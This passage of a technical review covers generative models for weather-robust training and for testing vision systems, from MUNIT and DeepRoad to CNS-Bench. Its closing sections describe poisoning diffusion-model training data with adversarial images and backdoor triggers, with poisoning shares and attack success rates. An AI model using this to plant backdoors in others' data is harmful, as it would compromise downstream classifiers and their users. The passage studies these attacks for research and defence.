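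Robey and colleagues restrict the generated weather further by keeping every number in $z$ between −1 and 1. If they trained their generator with MUNIT's usual normal distribution, only about 5% of its eight-number style vectors fall within these limits, and the classifier never trains on the rest. They leave other limits to future work.

MUNIT also has no definition of content beyond what its losses imply. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021), a survey, calls this MUNIT's major drawback and adds that it is hard to measure how independent the extracted content is of the set an image came from. For the transferred label of a speed limit sign to stay correct, the number must be part of the content. The losses don't guarantee this, because unpaired sets allow maps that swap classes here too.

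### Three ways to search for bad weather

Finding the exact maximum over $z$ is too hard, so Robey and colleagues use three approximations.

| Method | How it chooses $z$ | Generator calls per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw (model-based data augmentation, MDA) | At random | 1 |
| Worst of $k$ (model-based robust training, MRT) | Draws $k$ values and keeps the one with the highest loss | About $k$ |
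| Gradient search (model-based adversarial training, MAT) | Takes $T$ steps that each raise the loss | About $T$, each with a gradient calculation |

The table gives the random draw in its simplest form. Robey and colleagues also add several random versions of each image at once, which raises the cost in proportion. A step of the gradient search is

$$z\leftarrow\Pi_Z\big[z+\alpha\,\nabla_z J(\theta,G(x,z),c)\big],$$

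where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_Z$ moves $z$ back to the nearest allowed value if the step leaves $Z$. The search works only if we can differentiate the loss through the generator, whereas random draws need nothing but its output. All three methods also train on the clear photographs.

In Robey and colleagues' pseudocode, the worst-of-$k$ search adds up the loss over the whole batch and keeps the set of draws with the highest total. This makes it weaker than choosing the worst draw for each image. If losses vary roughly normally from draw to draw, the worst of ten draws for a single image is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For a batch of 64 images, choosing the worst of ten totals raises the loss per image by only about 0.2 of those standard deviations, because easy and difficult draws largely cancel. With large batches, the method should therefore behave much like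 a random draw.

### Evidence from mild snow and borrowed generators

Light snow is easier to photograph than a blizzard, so it is useful to test whether a generator trained only on mild corruption can prepare a classifier for severe corruption. Robey and colleagues tested this on CURE-TSR, a set of traffic-sign images with several kinds of corruption at severity levels from 1 to 5. They trained their generator on unlabelled images at levels 0 (clean) and 2. They then compared the worst-of-10 method with standard and adversarial training, both of which used the level 2 images with correct labels. The table gives percentage accuracy at level 5.

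| Corruption | Standard training, labelled level 2 images | Adversarial training, labelled level 2 images | Worst of 10, unlabelled level 2 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Loss of colour | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |

This result is good evidence for the approach, because the competing methods had more information. The gap was small for snow at level 3 (88.0% against 86.5% for standard training) and grew with severity. The generator may have helped by making more versions of each sign than the labelled images showed.

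Generators also worked on images unlike those they had learned from. In one experiment, the generator learned from ten ImageNet classes and the classifier had to recognise fifty others. For five kinds of corruption, random draws from the generator raised accuracy by 9 to 26 percentage points over standard training. Training a generator on separate classes may also reduce the risk of label swaps, since the generator has never seen the classes it would have to swap.

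A snow generator borrowed from another dataset helped less, however, than one trained on the traffic signs themselves. A classifier trained in the standard way only on clean signs got 52.0% right in snow. The best of the three methods reached 62.2% with a generator trained on ImageNet photographs and 74.5% with one trained on the traffic signs. The quality of the generator also mattered. Robey and colleagues saved a generator at eight points during its training on house numbers with altered contrast, and the later versions gave better classifiers.

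The snow in CURE-TSR is artificial, and the same photograph appears at every level from clear to blizzard. This makes the problem easier than it would be with real snow, because the clear and snowy sets contain the same kinds of scene and the same proportion of each sign. Real collections of clear and snowy photographs may differ in both.

### The Lincoln Laboratory study

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, tested the three methods again at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They used 14 sign classes from CURE-TSR, with 19,610 clean images for training and 3,334 test images at each severity from 1 to 5. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the classifier had only four layers. The generator followed MUNIT. They set $k=10$ and $T=10$, trained each classifier from five random starting points, and averaged the results.

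They set the generator to severity 2 or 5, which limits how strongly it can alter an image. The comparison also included AugMix, which mixes hand-designed changes such as rotations and colour shifts but isn't designed to imitate weather. The table gives percentage accuracy at severity 5.

| Training method | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean images only | Under 70 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, on pixels | Under 70 | 54.0 |
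| AugMix | About 55 | 29.7 |
| Random draw, generator at severity 5 | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Worst of 10, generator at severity 5 | 76.2 | 59.5 |
| Gradient search, generator at severity 5 | 75.8 | 62.8 |
| Random draw, generator at severity 2 | Not given | 66.1 |
| Gradient search, generator at severity 2 | Not given | 70.2 |

The generator clearly helped in snow, where the method of choosing $z$ made almost no difference. In rain, with the generator at severity 5, the gain over standard training was only 1.3 points with a random draw and 1.6 with the worst of ten draws, but 4.9 with gradient search.

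Changing the generator's severity setting mattered more. In rain, training at severity 2 gained 12.3 points over standard training with gradient search and 8.2 with the random draw, although the test images had severity 5. These results don't fit the researchers' general conclusion that training at severity 5 gives more robustness to strong corruption. That conclusion held for snow, where the higher setting added 2 to 3 points for some methods. The researchers mention gradient search in rain as an exception, but the random draw shows the same pattern.

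They do not explain why milder rain worked better. The generator at severity 5 may sometimes hide or change the sign, so that the classifier trains on wrong labels. Showing the generated images to people, or to a classifier that reads rainy signs well, could test this. The result agrees with the earlier work, in which a generator trained on level 2 rain also did well at level 5.

The researchers identified severity 2 as the better setting from the test results. An engineer without labelled images of heavy rain would have no obvious way to do this, so 70.2% is a somewhat optimistic estimate of what the method would achieve in use.

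#### What the significance tests cover

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared the mean accuracy of the best random-draw classifier and the best gradient-search classifier at severity 5, using Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both sets of results vary equally. In snow, the difference was not significant ($p=0.650$), with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 points in favour of gradient search to 1.9 points in favour of the random draw. In rain, gradient search was significantly better ($p=0.016$), with an interval of 1.0 to 7.2 points in its favour.

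They also tested calibration error, the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. A classifier that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time has a gap of 30 points. The two methods did not differ significantly in snow ($p=0.591$) or rain ($p=0.343$). The researchers recommend the random draw as an alternative that takes little compute and, they say, causes no statistically significant drop in performance, but their own test found a significant drop in accuracy in rain.

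None of the tests compares a generator with standard training. The rain interval extends about 3 points on either side of its centre, so if the other classifiers varied as much between runs, gains of 1.3 and 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. The gains in snow and at severity 2 are much larger. Calibration error at severity 5 was also lower with the generator, at about 20% to 22% in both kinds of weather, compared with 30% or more for standard training.

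#### Cost and missing comparisons

Training took longest with gradient search, followed by the worst of ten and then the random draw. Adversarial training on pixels was faster than all three, even though it takes ten gradient steps and the random draw calls the generator only once. The classifier is so small that running the generator probably takes up most of the training time. With a large classifier, the generator would take up a smaller share.

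Starting the gradient search from a random draw, or from the worst of ten draws, did not reliably improve it. Starting from the worst of ten gave 60.1% accuracy in severe rain, compared with 62.8% for gradient search alone. Robey and colleagues had found that random methods usually matched or beat gradient search. On house numbers with altered brightness, accuracy fell from 81.9% with one gradient step to 75.7% with ten, while the worst of ten draws gave 82.6%. A random draw is therefore a sensible first choice, although the rain results show that a gradient search can sometimes be worth the extra computation.

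AugMix is a poor baseline in both studies. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out the part of its loss that makes a network give consistent answers for different versions of an image. In the ImageNet experiment by Robey and colleagues, AugMix scored between 0.56% and 1.10% on three of the five corruptions. Guessing among fifty classes would give 2%, so something may have gone wrong in training or testing.

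A comparison with a simple program that draws snow or rain would be more informative. Without one, we can't tell how much of the gain required a learned generator. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one dataset, one small network, one type of generator and two corruptions.

### Matching a library instead of training a generator

*Robust Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, 2026) uses programs of this kind. Its method, Robust-GCD, searches a library of 18 families of corruption, such as blur, sensor noise, fog and snow, each at five severities, for the entry that best matches the corrupted images. It then applies that entry to clean, labelled images.

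Robust-GCD has a harder task than reading known signs. It receives clean labelled images of some classes and an unlabelled pool that also contains new classes, and it has to sort the whole pool by class. An unknown share of the pool is corrupted, and its images are labelled neither by class nor as clean or corrupted.

1. It measures noise, contrast, saturation, brightness and two kinds of sharpness in every image it samples from the pool, and scores how unusual the combination is compared with the clean labelled images.
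2. It estimates how many images are corrupted. Each image gets a $p$-value, roughly the share of clean images that look at least as unusual. Among 1,000 clean images, about 500 would have a value above 0.5. If only 375 do, the estimated corrupted share is $1-375/500=25\%$.
3. It takes that share of the sample, starting with the most unusual images, as its target.
4. It applies all 90 library entries to clean labelled images and keeps the eight whose six measurements come closest to the target's.
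5. It compares these eight with the target using the internal features of DINO, a vision network that learned without labels. The winner has the smallest maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples that is zero when their distributions are identical.

Labelled images keep their labels when they are corrupted. The new classes have no labelled images, so the method later takes the pool images it classifies with the most confidence, corrupts them in the same way and uses its predictions as their labels.

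#### How well the matching worked

Wang corrupted the 47 pools with entries from the same library, and the matcher identified the right family in all of them and the right severity in 41. Five of the six severity errors were one step too low. The final comparison was useful because the matcher misidentified zoom blur as motion blur in three of four pools when using only the six simple measurements. The right answer was always among the 90 options, so this was a much easier problem than learning an unfamiliar corruption.

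The table shows the effect of corrupting a quarter of the pool at severity 5, averaged over the families that Wang tested on each dataset. SimGCD, an existing method for the same task, assumes a clean pool. The figures are percentages of images sorted correctly.

| Dataset | SimGCD, clean pool | SimGCD, corrupted pool | Robust-GCD, corrupted pool | SimGCD, corrupted images of known classes | Robust-GCD, corrupted images of known classes |
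|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.0 | 59.4 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 83.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.2 | 51.8 | 71.6 | 3.9 | 61.0 |
| Birds | 61.1 | 41.6 | 55.2 | 3.1 | 53.6 |
| Cars | 49.7 | 33.4 | 49.1 | 0.2 | 61.8 |
| Aircraft | 54.6 | 40.1 | 46.4 | 1.0 | 50.4 |

Robust-GCD regained 43% to 96% of the accuracy that SimGCD had lost. Each figure comes from a single run, but most of the gains are so large that random variation is unlikely to explain them.

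A badly matched corruption was almost useless for training. On CIFAR-100 images with severe noise, training with the matching corruption gave 58.5% accuracy on corrupted images of known classes. Using the same family of corruption at severity 1 gave 2.3%, and using blur instead of noise gave 0.0%. Unlike in the rain experiments, training on a mild corruption did not prepare the classifier for a severe one.

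Matching the corruption exactly mattered less when the training images were varied. Wang also corrupted each image using a randomly chosen family from the library at severity 5. Accuracy over the whole noisy pool was then 68.9%, compared with 69.7% for the matched corruption and 50.7% for SimGCD. For fog, the figures were 65.0%, 68.3% and 51.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on a variety of severe corruptions, although it helped that Wang knew the right severity. When severity was also random, accuracy fell to 65.3% for noise and 61.9% for fog.

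#### When the library is not enough

To test the method on a corruption missing from its library, Wang removed glass blur, which displaces pixels as if the image were seen through frosted glass. On CIFAR-100, the matcher then selected a slight change in brightness instead, and the method classified only 2.6% of the corrupted known-class images correctly. On the bird photographs, it classified none correctly.

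In such cases, Robust-GCD can fit a new operator. It first measures how far the best library entry is from the target, in units of the distance between two sets of clean images. If the excess is at least 5 units and at least 2% of the pool seems corrupted, it adjusts the new operator's blur, pixel displacement, noise and colour until the result resembles the target. This amounts to training a very restricted generator from unpaired data. Because the operator can alter only appearance, it can do little to turn one class into another.

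For glass blur on the birds, the fitted operator had an excess of 6.0 units and raised accuracy on corrupted known-class images to 47.8%. On CIFAR-100, the best fit had an excess of 15.0 units, and accuracy reached only 4.6%. A pool with half noise and half blur was easier to fit. No single library entry matched it, but a mixture of two fitted operators came within 0.2 units on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 units on the birds. The mixture raised accuracy on those images from 28.1% to 42.8% for CIFAR-100 and from 28.4% to 48.8% for the birds.

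The distance gives users a warning that requires no labels. The fallback never started in the 52 pools that were clean or had a corruption from the library. Wang acknowledges that it is still unknown how close a fitted operator must be.

A library is probably enough for common faults in cameras and image files, such as blur, noise and heavy compression, if the measured distance is small. It may also be enough for weather, but Wang's snowy pools came from the same program that the matcher could choose, so his results don't show how well that program imitates real snow. If the imitation is poor, a generator trained on real photographs would be more useful. Neither the library nor the fitted operator could reproduce the face company's sunglasses, because they can only change the appearance of what is already in the picture.

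## Generated images for finding failures in vision systems

A generator that adds snow to training images can also add it to test images. Even if the original images have no labels, the tester can check whether adding snow changes the system's answer.

### Comparing a model with itself

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Someone testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 0.37, but does know that $\sin(-0.37)$ must equal $-\sin(0.37)$. If the program's two answers break this rule, at least one of them is wrong. In general, the tester picks a change $f_I$ to the input $i$, works out the change $f_O$ that should follow in the output, and checks whether the program $p$ satisfies

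$$p(f_I(i))=f_O(p(i)).$$

Testers usually alter an image in a way that should not change the vision system's output, so any change in output signals a fault. This requires no label, even for the original image. However, it tests consistency rather than accuracy, so a steering system that always drove straight ahead would pass.

### DeepRoad: snow and rain for steering models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, tested networks that receive images from a car's front camera and output a steering angle. These are not classifiers, so the test needs a tolerance. A frame $i$ counts as inconsistent if

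$$|M(i)-M(\tau(i))|>\epsilon,$$

where $M$ is the steering model, $\tau$ adds the weather and $\epsilon$ is between 10° and 40°.

The training data for $\tau$ combined sunny highway recordings from the online school Udacity with 1,000 frames from a YouTube video of heavy snow and 1,000 from another of hard rain. The YouTube frames are unlabelled corrupted samples, with no steering angles and no sunny counterparts. The translator, UNIT, uses adversarial and cycle losses like CycleGAN, but is also based on the assumption that a sunny frame and its snowy counterpart share one latent code. It adds snow by encoding a frame with the sunny encoder and decoding it with the snowy decoder. Because each kind of weather came from a single video, the generator could also learn features specific to that road or camera.

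The table gives the number of inconsistent frames for three models from a Udacity competition.

| Weather | Model | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
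| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The sunny recordings contain 20,826 frames, so Autumn was inconsistent on at least 56% of them in snow and 25% in rain. All of its inconsistent outputs in rain were off by more than 40°, a very large swing on a highway. Autumn seems to have stopped working altogether on these images, rather than responding wrongly to wet roads.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it does not use earlier frames, whereas Chauffeur uses the previous 100. But Autumn's input is optical flow, the apparent motion in the video, and UNIT translates each frame separately. If the generated snow or rain changes erratically between frames, Autumn may respond to motion that would not appear in real video.

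Rwightman was the most consistent of the three models, although the other two had ranked above it in the competition. A tester who wants a safe car therefore needs to measure accuracy as well as consistency.

### CAGFuzz: a search without a corruption

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an altered input if it makes the program run code that earlier inputs did not reach, then alters it further. This works poorly for neural networks, which run much the same code for every image. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test image activates:

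$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

Here $T$ is the set of test images, $N$ is the set of neurons and $t$ is a threshold. Coverage depends heavily on $t$. If four of a network's six neurons exceed 0 but only one exceeds 0.75, coverage is 67% at $t = 0$ and 17% at $t = 0.75$.

Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019), in *CAGFuzz*, use a CycleGAN to alter the images. Their search repeats four steps.

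1. It picks a seed image from a pool, favouring recent additions. The probability is proportional to $e^{t_i}$, where $t_i$ is the time at which image $i$ joined, so an image that joined one unit of time later is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked.
2. It runs the seed through the CycleGAN several times. Any variety must come from added randomness, since CycleGAN itself has none.
3. It compares the results with the seed, using features from VGG-19, a network trained to recognise photographs. It requires a cosine similarity above 0.9 and keeps the five closest images.
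4. It runs the classifier on these and adds an image to the pool if it activates more neurons than the seed did, such as 35 out of 100 instead of 32.

The last step doesn't guarantee higher coverage for the whole test set, because other images may already have activated all 35 neurons.

Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione train a CycleGAN on two equal halves of an ordinary dataset, such as the MNIST digits. Neither half is corrupted, so the generator has no systematic corruption to learn. The test image is the round trip $F(G(x))$, which the cycle loss trains to match $x$. It therefore differs from $x$ only where the CycleGAN failed to restore it, and one that restored every image perfectly would produce no useful tests.

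Of four methods, CAGFuzz reached the highest neuron coverage on six of nine networks, but the gains were often small. On a digit network with 52 neurons, CAGFuzz raised coverage from 20 neurons (38.46%) to 24 (46.15%), while DeepXplore covered 30. On ImageNet, CAGFuzz raised one network's coverage from 13.33% to 14.54%.

The search for errors started from 2,000 correctly classified images in each of three datasets. The classifiers misclassified 1,898 of the 6,000 generated images: 894 from MNIST, 284 from CIFAR-10 and 720 from ImageNet. A substitute for the fuzzer DeepHunter, built from its eight image transformations, found 1,319 errors. The fast gradient sign method, the formula behind the panda example, found 509, and DeepXplore found 72.

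These are errors only if the images still belong to their original classes, which Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione infer from the similarity of their VGG-19 features. VGG-19 was trained on photographs, so its features may not capture the small stroke that turns a handwritten 4 into a 9.

They also report that retraining with generated images raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 77.26% to 95.96%. They put 65% of the generated images into the training set and the rest into the test set. Each seed produces several similar images, so near-copies could easily end up in both sets, which would inflate the result.

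### Whether the model or the image is at fault

A wrong answer on a generated image may be the generator's fault, either because the image is unrealistic or because its class has changed.

The earlier tool DeepTest imitated rain by drawing lines across the picture. In the later, published version of *DeepRoad*, Zhang and colleagues argue that such images make it hard to tell whether the model or the testing method caused a failure. But in the original study, they judged the realism of their own snow and rain only by eye.

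CAGFuzz adds no corruption, yet 32% of its images changed the classifier's answer, which shows how serious the problem could be. DeepRoad's counts may include many failures of the same kind, although its generator and models are different. Encoding a sunny frame and decoding it with UNIT's sunny decoder would be a simple control, because any resulting change in the steering angle could not be due to snow.

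Zhang and colleagues also added a detector for unfamiliar images to the published version. It compares the VGG features of a new image with those of the training images and rejects the image if the average distance is too large. In their tests, snowy and rainy images were clearly separate from the sunny training images. The detector could provide a warning when a car encounters weather that was missing from its steering model's training data, but it would be a poor filter for generated tests because it would reject real snowy images along with badly generated ones.

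#### How often generated tests are invalid

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people assess whether generated images were valid, meaning that a person could confidently give them one of the classifier's labels. Five generators altered images of the digit 5 or, for ImageNet, of pizza until the classifier's answer changed. Two people judged each result, and the researchers discarded images on which the two disagreed.

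The table gives percentages for handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). "Same digit" is the share of valid images that still showed a 5.

| Generator | What it alters | MNIST: valid | MNIST: same digit | SVHN: valid | SVHN: same digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Lighting, patches, squares | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 |
| DLFuzz | Slight pixel noise | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 |
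| Sinvad | Latent code of a generative model | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 |
| Feature Perturbations | Internal features of a generative model | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 |

Most images were valid, but on house numbers only 38% of the valid ones kept their label on average. The failures Sinvad reported on house numbers were usually pictures that had become a different digit, which the classifier may well have read correctly. The search contributes to this because it looks for images on which the classifier disagrees with the original label, and images that have changed class meet that criterion.

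The 38% figure probably overstates the damage. DLFuzz makes only slight changes, yet people no longer saw a 5 in half of its valid house numbers. SVHN images are tiny and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so people may misread the originals too. The comparison did not include unaltered house numbers, which would have shown how often this happens. None of the five generators learned from corrupted samples, so the figures do not apply directly to DeepRoad.

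Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validity detectors. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. After training on the classifier's data, the network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the detectors mark an image as invalid when the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. The detectors accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time.

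The detectors' mistakes show that they measure how closely a picture resembles the training data, not whether it makes sense. They accepted every ImageNet picture, but people agreed about only 10 of Sinvad's 20 ImageNet pictures and judged 4 of those 10 invalid. People judged 61% of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers valid, but the detectors accepted at most 1%. Neither detector checks whether the label is still correct. For now, human review is the most reliable check, but it is expensive for thousands of images.

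### Whether neuron coverage tracks faults

CAGFuzz is based on the assumption that tests which activate more neurons are better at finding faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption by adding a term that raises neuron coverage to two standard adversarial attacks. They produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks, with more than 200,000 images in total.

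They then measured how coverage correlated with the success of the attacks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. The correlation between coverage and how natural the images looked was strongly positive in 1 result and negative in 44. Tests with higher coverage also tended to concentrate the networks' answers on fewer classes.

The "defects" in this study are successful adversarial attacks, so the results may not hold for failures in snow or rain. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call coverage useless, but they warn against using it as the goal of a search, which is close to how CAGFuzz uses it.

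Other work supports this. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its conclusion in its title. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests from DeepHunter and found that quality did not improve as coverage rose.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the earlier successes were credited to coverage but came from searches already aimed at finding adversarial examples. The same may be true of CAGFuzz. Its error counts come from a comparison with other tools, and measuring what the coverage rule contributes would require running CAGFuzz without it.

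Researchers have since proposed more elaborate measures. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews one that works layer by layer and accounts for the distribution of the data, so the question is still open.

### Adjustable weather from a diffusion model

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen et al., 2025) tested more than 40 ImageNet classifiers on images generated by the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. The images showed 100 classes with 14 alterations, including snow, rain, fog and several artistic styles. Generating them did not require a set of corrupted images, because Stable Diffusion had already learned what phrases such as "in heavy snow" mean.

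For each class and alteration, they trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, that moves the output from a plain picture of the class towards an altered one. The model's weights become

$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}},$$

where $s$ sets the severity, from 0 to 2.5. The adapter is active only for the last 75% of the denoising steps, so the layout of the picture mostly survives. A tester can raise $s$ gradually and record the point at which a classifier first fails.

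Stronger alterations left fewer pictures that still matched their labels. In a sample with snow and cartoon alterations, 99.6% of the pictures that clearly showed their class at severity 0 still did at severity 0.5, but only 71% did at 2.5. Automatic checks approved the easy pictures, and people judged the rest.

Dünkel and colleagues therefore filter the pictures with four measures. Two compare the picture with a text description, and two compare it with its unaltered version. The filter removes any picture that fails at least two of the four. On labelled examples, it removed 88% of the pictures that no longer showed their class and 12% of the good ones. A filter based on text alone removed 90% of the bad pictures and 36% of the good ones. With no filter, classifiers looked worse than they were. With the text filter, they looked more robust than they were, because the good pictures it removed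 were often difficult ones.

The filter left 192,168 of 420,000 pictures. People checked 300 of these and found 3 that no longer showed their class. That is a much better result than Riccio and Tonella's, but Dünkel and colleagues checked pictures from the whole benchmark, while Riccio and Tonella checked only pictures that had changed a classifier's answer, where wrong labels are likely to be more common.

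The ranking of the classifiers sometimes changed with severity. In the painting style, for example, a standard vision transformer did better than the others at low severity and worse at high severity. Failures in snow increased gradually, but in the cartoon style many classifiers failed suddenly at severity 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest some may have answered "comic book", which is an ImageNet class and arguably a fair answer.

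They also compared the generated weather with real photographs. A classifier got 70.3% right on 273 real photographs in snow. Its accuracy on the generated pictures stayed at about 95% up to severity 1.5 and remained above 70.3% even in stronger snow. They attribute the gap to other difficulties in the real photographs, such as poor image quality and partly hidden objects. Mild generated weather may also be too easy, since people could clearly identify the alteration in only 49% of pictures at severity 1.5. A classifier that does well on the generated pictures could therefore still fail in real snow.

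## Diffusion models trained on adversarial images

Unlike snow, an adversarial perturbation depends on the classifier under attack, so it is less obvious that a generative model could learn to produce one from example images alone. Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) tested this on handwritten digits in *Deceptive Diffusion* and found that a diffusion model trained on adversarial images produces new ones, even though the classifier plays no part in training the diffusion model.

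### From attacked digits to new ones

The experiment used MNIST digits and a small neural network classifier with 99.02% test accuracy. It had four steps.

1. The researchers attacked all 60,000 training images with PGDL2, which repeats the idea behind the panda example. It takes a small step that raises the classifier's loss, then another, and scales the total change back whenever it exceeds a limit. They allowed up to 1,000 steps per image and accepted any wrong answer as a success.
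2. The attack succeeded on 51,918 images (86.5%), and they kept only these.
3. They trained a diffusion model on the altered images, each labelled with the digit it originally showed. The network that predicts the noise receives this label along with the noisy image and the noise level, so a user can later request a particular digit.
4. They generated 100 images of each digit and gave them to the classifier.

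The classifier's answer differed from the requested digit for 93.6% of the new images, and it recognised none of the 100 nines. When the researchers trained the same kind of model on ordinary digits, the classifier's answer matched the requested digit for 99.5% of the output. The errors therefore came from the altered training images, not from a general inability to draw digits.

The 86.5% for PGDL2 is calculated over all its attacks, including the failed ones, which the researchers removed before training. Every image in the training set was therefore misclassified, while about 6% of the generated images did not fool the classifier. The two percentages therefore don't show that the diffusion model is a better attacker than PGDL2.

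### How the model learned about a classifier it had no access to

The diffusion model was not given the classifier or its wrong answers, but the classifier made much the same mistakes on the generated images as on the attacked ones. For each digit, Beerens and colleagues counted how often the classifier gave each of the ten possible answers on the attacked training images and on the generated ones. The correlation between the two sets of counts ranged from 0.79 for threes to 0.98 for fives, and was at least 0.90 for seven of the ten digits.

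The likely explanation is that the training images contain information about the classifier. PGDL2 calculated every change from the classifier's gradients, and the changes that make the classifier label a three as an eight probably have features in common. During training, the diffusion model learns to separate random noise from the underlying image. That image includes the attack's perturbation, so the model learns to restore the perturbation along with the digit.

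The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each one compares only ten numbers and so depends heavily on whether the most common wrong answers agree. Some digits also resemble each other, so the classifier might confuse the same pairs if the digits were merely badly drawn. Comparing the generated images with blurred or noisy digits would show how much of the pattern is specific to the attack. The error rate of 93.6% is more convincing, because bad drawing alone would have to be extreme to cause so many mistakes.

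### Sampling instead of translating

CycleGAN and MUNIT learn to alter a given clean image. The model in *Deceptive Diffusion* learns the corrupted distribution itself, separately for each digit $c$, and draws new images from it:

$$y\sim Q(y\mid c).$$

The diffusion model starts from random noise and needs no clean images. Because it does not change an existing image, the ambiguity of unpaired data does not arise.

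For the same reason, a tester has no clean version of $y$ to compare it with and can't see which alteration caused the wrong answer. The label is the digit that the user requested, not one transferred from a clean image, so it is right only if the model drew that digit. The face company could not use such a model in this way to add sunglasses to its own named photographs.

The corrupted samples in this experiment were labelled, because Beerens and colleagues made the adversarial images from images whose true classes they knew. A diffusion model can also learn without labels, but someone would then have to label its output, and the attacked classifier could not be used for this. A defender who collected adversarial images from actual use would face the same problem, and would probably have far fewer than 51,918 images.

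Beerens and colleagues suggest that their method could supply data for adversarial training, including kinds of error that ordinary attacks rarely produce. They mention medical images, where some classes have few examples. However, they did not retrain a classifier on the generated digits. Their correlations also give some reason to doubt that the method would supply many of the rare errors, since a model that reproduces the attack's pattern of mistakes will presumably produce few of the mistakes that are rare in the attack.

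### When only part of the training data is adversarial

People who train image generators often collect data from sources they don't control. To test the effect of partial poisoning, Beerens and colleagues replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the clean images of each digit with their attacked versions, and trained a separate model on each mixture. The classifier's accuracy on the generated images fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

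This is what we would expect from a model that reproduces its training data faithfully. If a share $\rho$ of the data is adversarial, a share $\rho$ of the output should be too, which gives

$$\text{accuracy}\approx(1-\rho)\times 99.5\%+\rho\times 6.4\%.$$

With $\rho=20\%$, this comes to about 81%. Someone who trained a generator on such a collection by the usual method would unknowingly create an unlimited source of adversarial images.

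The results show no sign of a safe level of poisoning. The trend may well continue down to 1%, but the smallest share tested was 20%, which is a lot for an attacker to insert into someone else's data. The attacker also has to choose a classifier in advance, because the perturbations are computed from its gradients.

The researchers also measured the distance between generated and clean digits, using the classifier's internal features. The distance grew with the share of adversarial data. For the fully poisoned model it was similar to the distance between attacked and clean digits, so the classifier represents the generated and attacked images similarly. Because the features come from the network under attack, the measure can't show whether the images also look alike to people.

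#### Triggers can become more common

A generator may reproduce a backdoor trigger out of proportion to its frequency in the training data. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) added a trigger to images of other classes, labelled them "garbage truck", and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a training set in which these images made up 10% of the total. When prompted for garbage trucks, the model produced images containing the trigger 73.4% of the time, and most of those images did not show a garbage truck.

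The rise is smaller than a comparison of 10% with 73.4% suggests, because all the poisoned images had the same label, one of ten. If the classes were about equal in size, roughly half of the images labelled "garbage truck" already contained the trigger. An increase from about 50% to 73.4% is still substantial. Pan and colleagues found that the increase grew with the guidance weight, which controls how closely the output follows the prompt. Beerens and colleagues describe sampling without guidance, which may be one reason they saw no such increase.

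A more frequent trigger is easier to detect. Pan and colleagues ran three existing detectors on the generated images and on the original training set, and all three did better on the generated images. For one trigger, at 5% poisoning, one detector's chance of ranking a poisoned image as more suspicious than a clean one rose from 56% to 77%.

At low poisoning rates, the generator also corrected many of the wrong labels, because most of its pictures with a trigger did show a garbage truck. With 1% poisoning, the attack succeeded 87.1% of the time against a classifier trained on the original images, but only 0.65% of the time against one trained on generated images. Training on generated images did not reliably prevent the attack, however. At 5% poisoning, the same trigger still succeeded 55.6% of the time, and on another dataset, a different trigger succeeded 47.7% of the time even at 1%.

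#### Faint patterns can disappear

In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) followed triggers from a diffusion model's training data, through the images it generates, to a classifier trained on those images. When they trained the diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10, the resulting classifiers had attack success rates from about 60% to nearly 100%. All the poisoned images had correct labels. But when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion in the ordinary way on images with a faint trigger, the attack success rate was only 2.5%.

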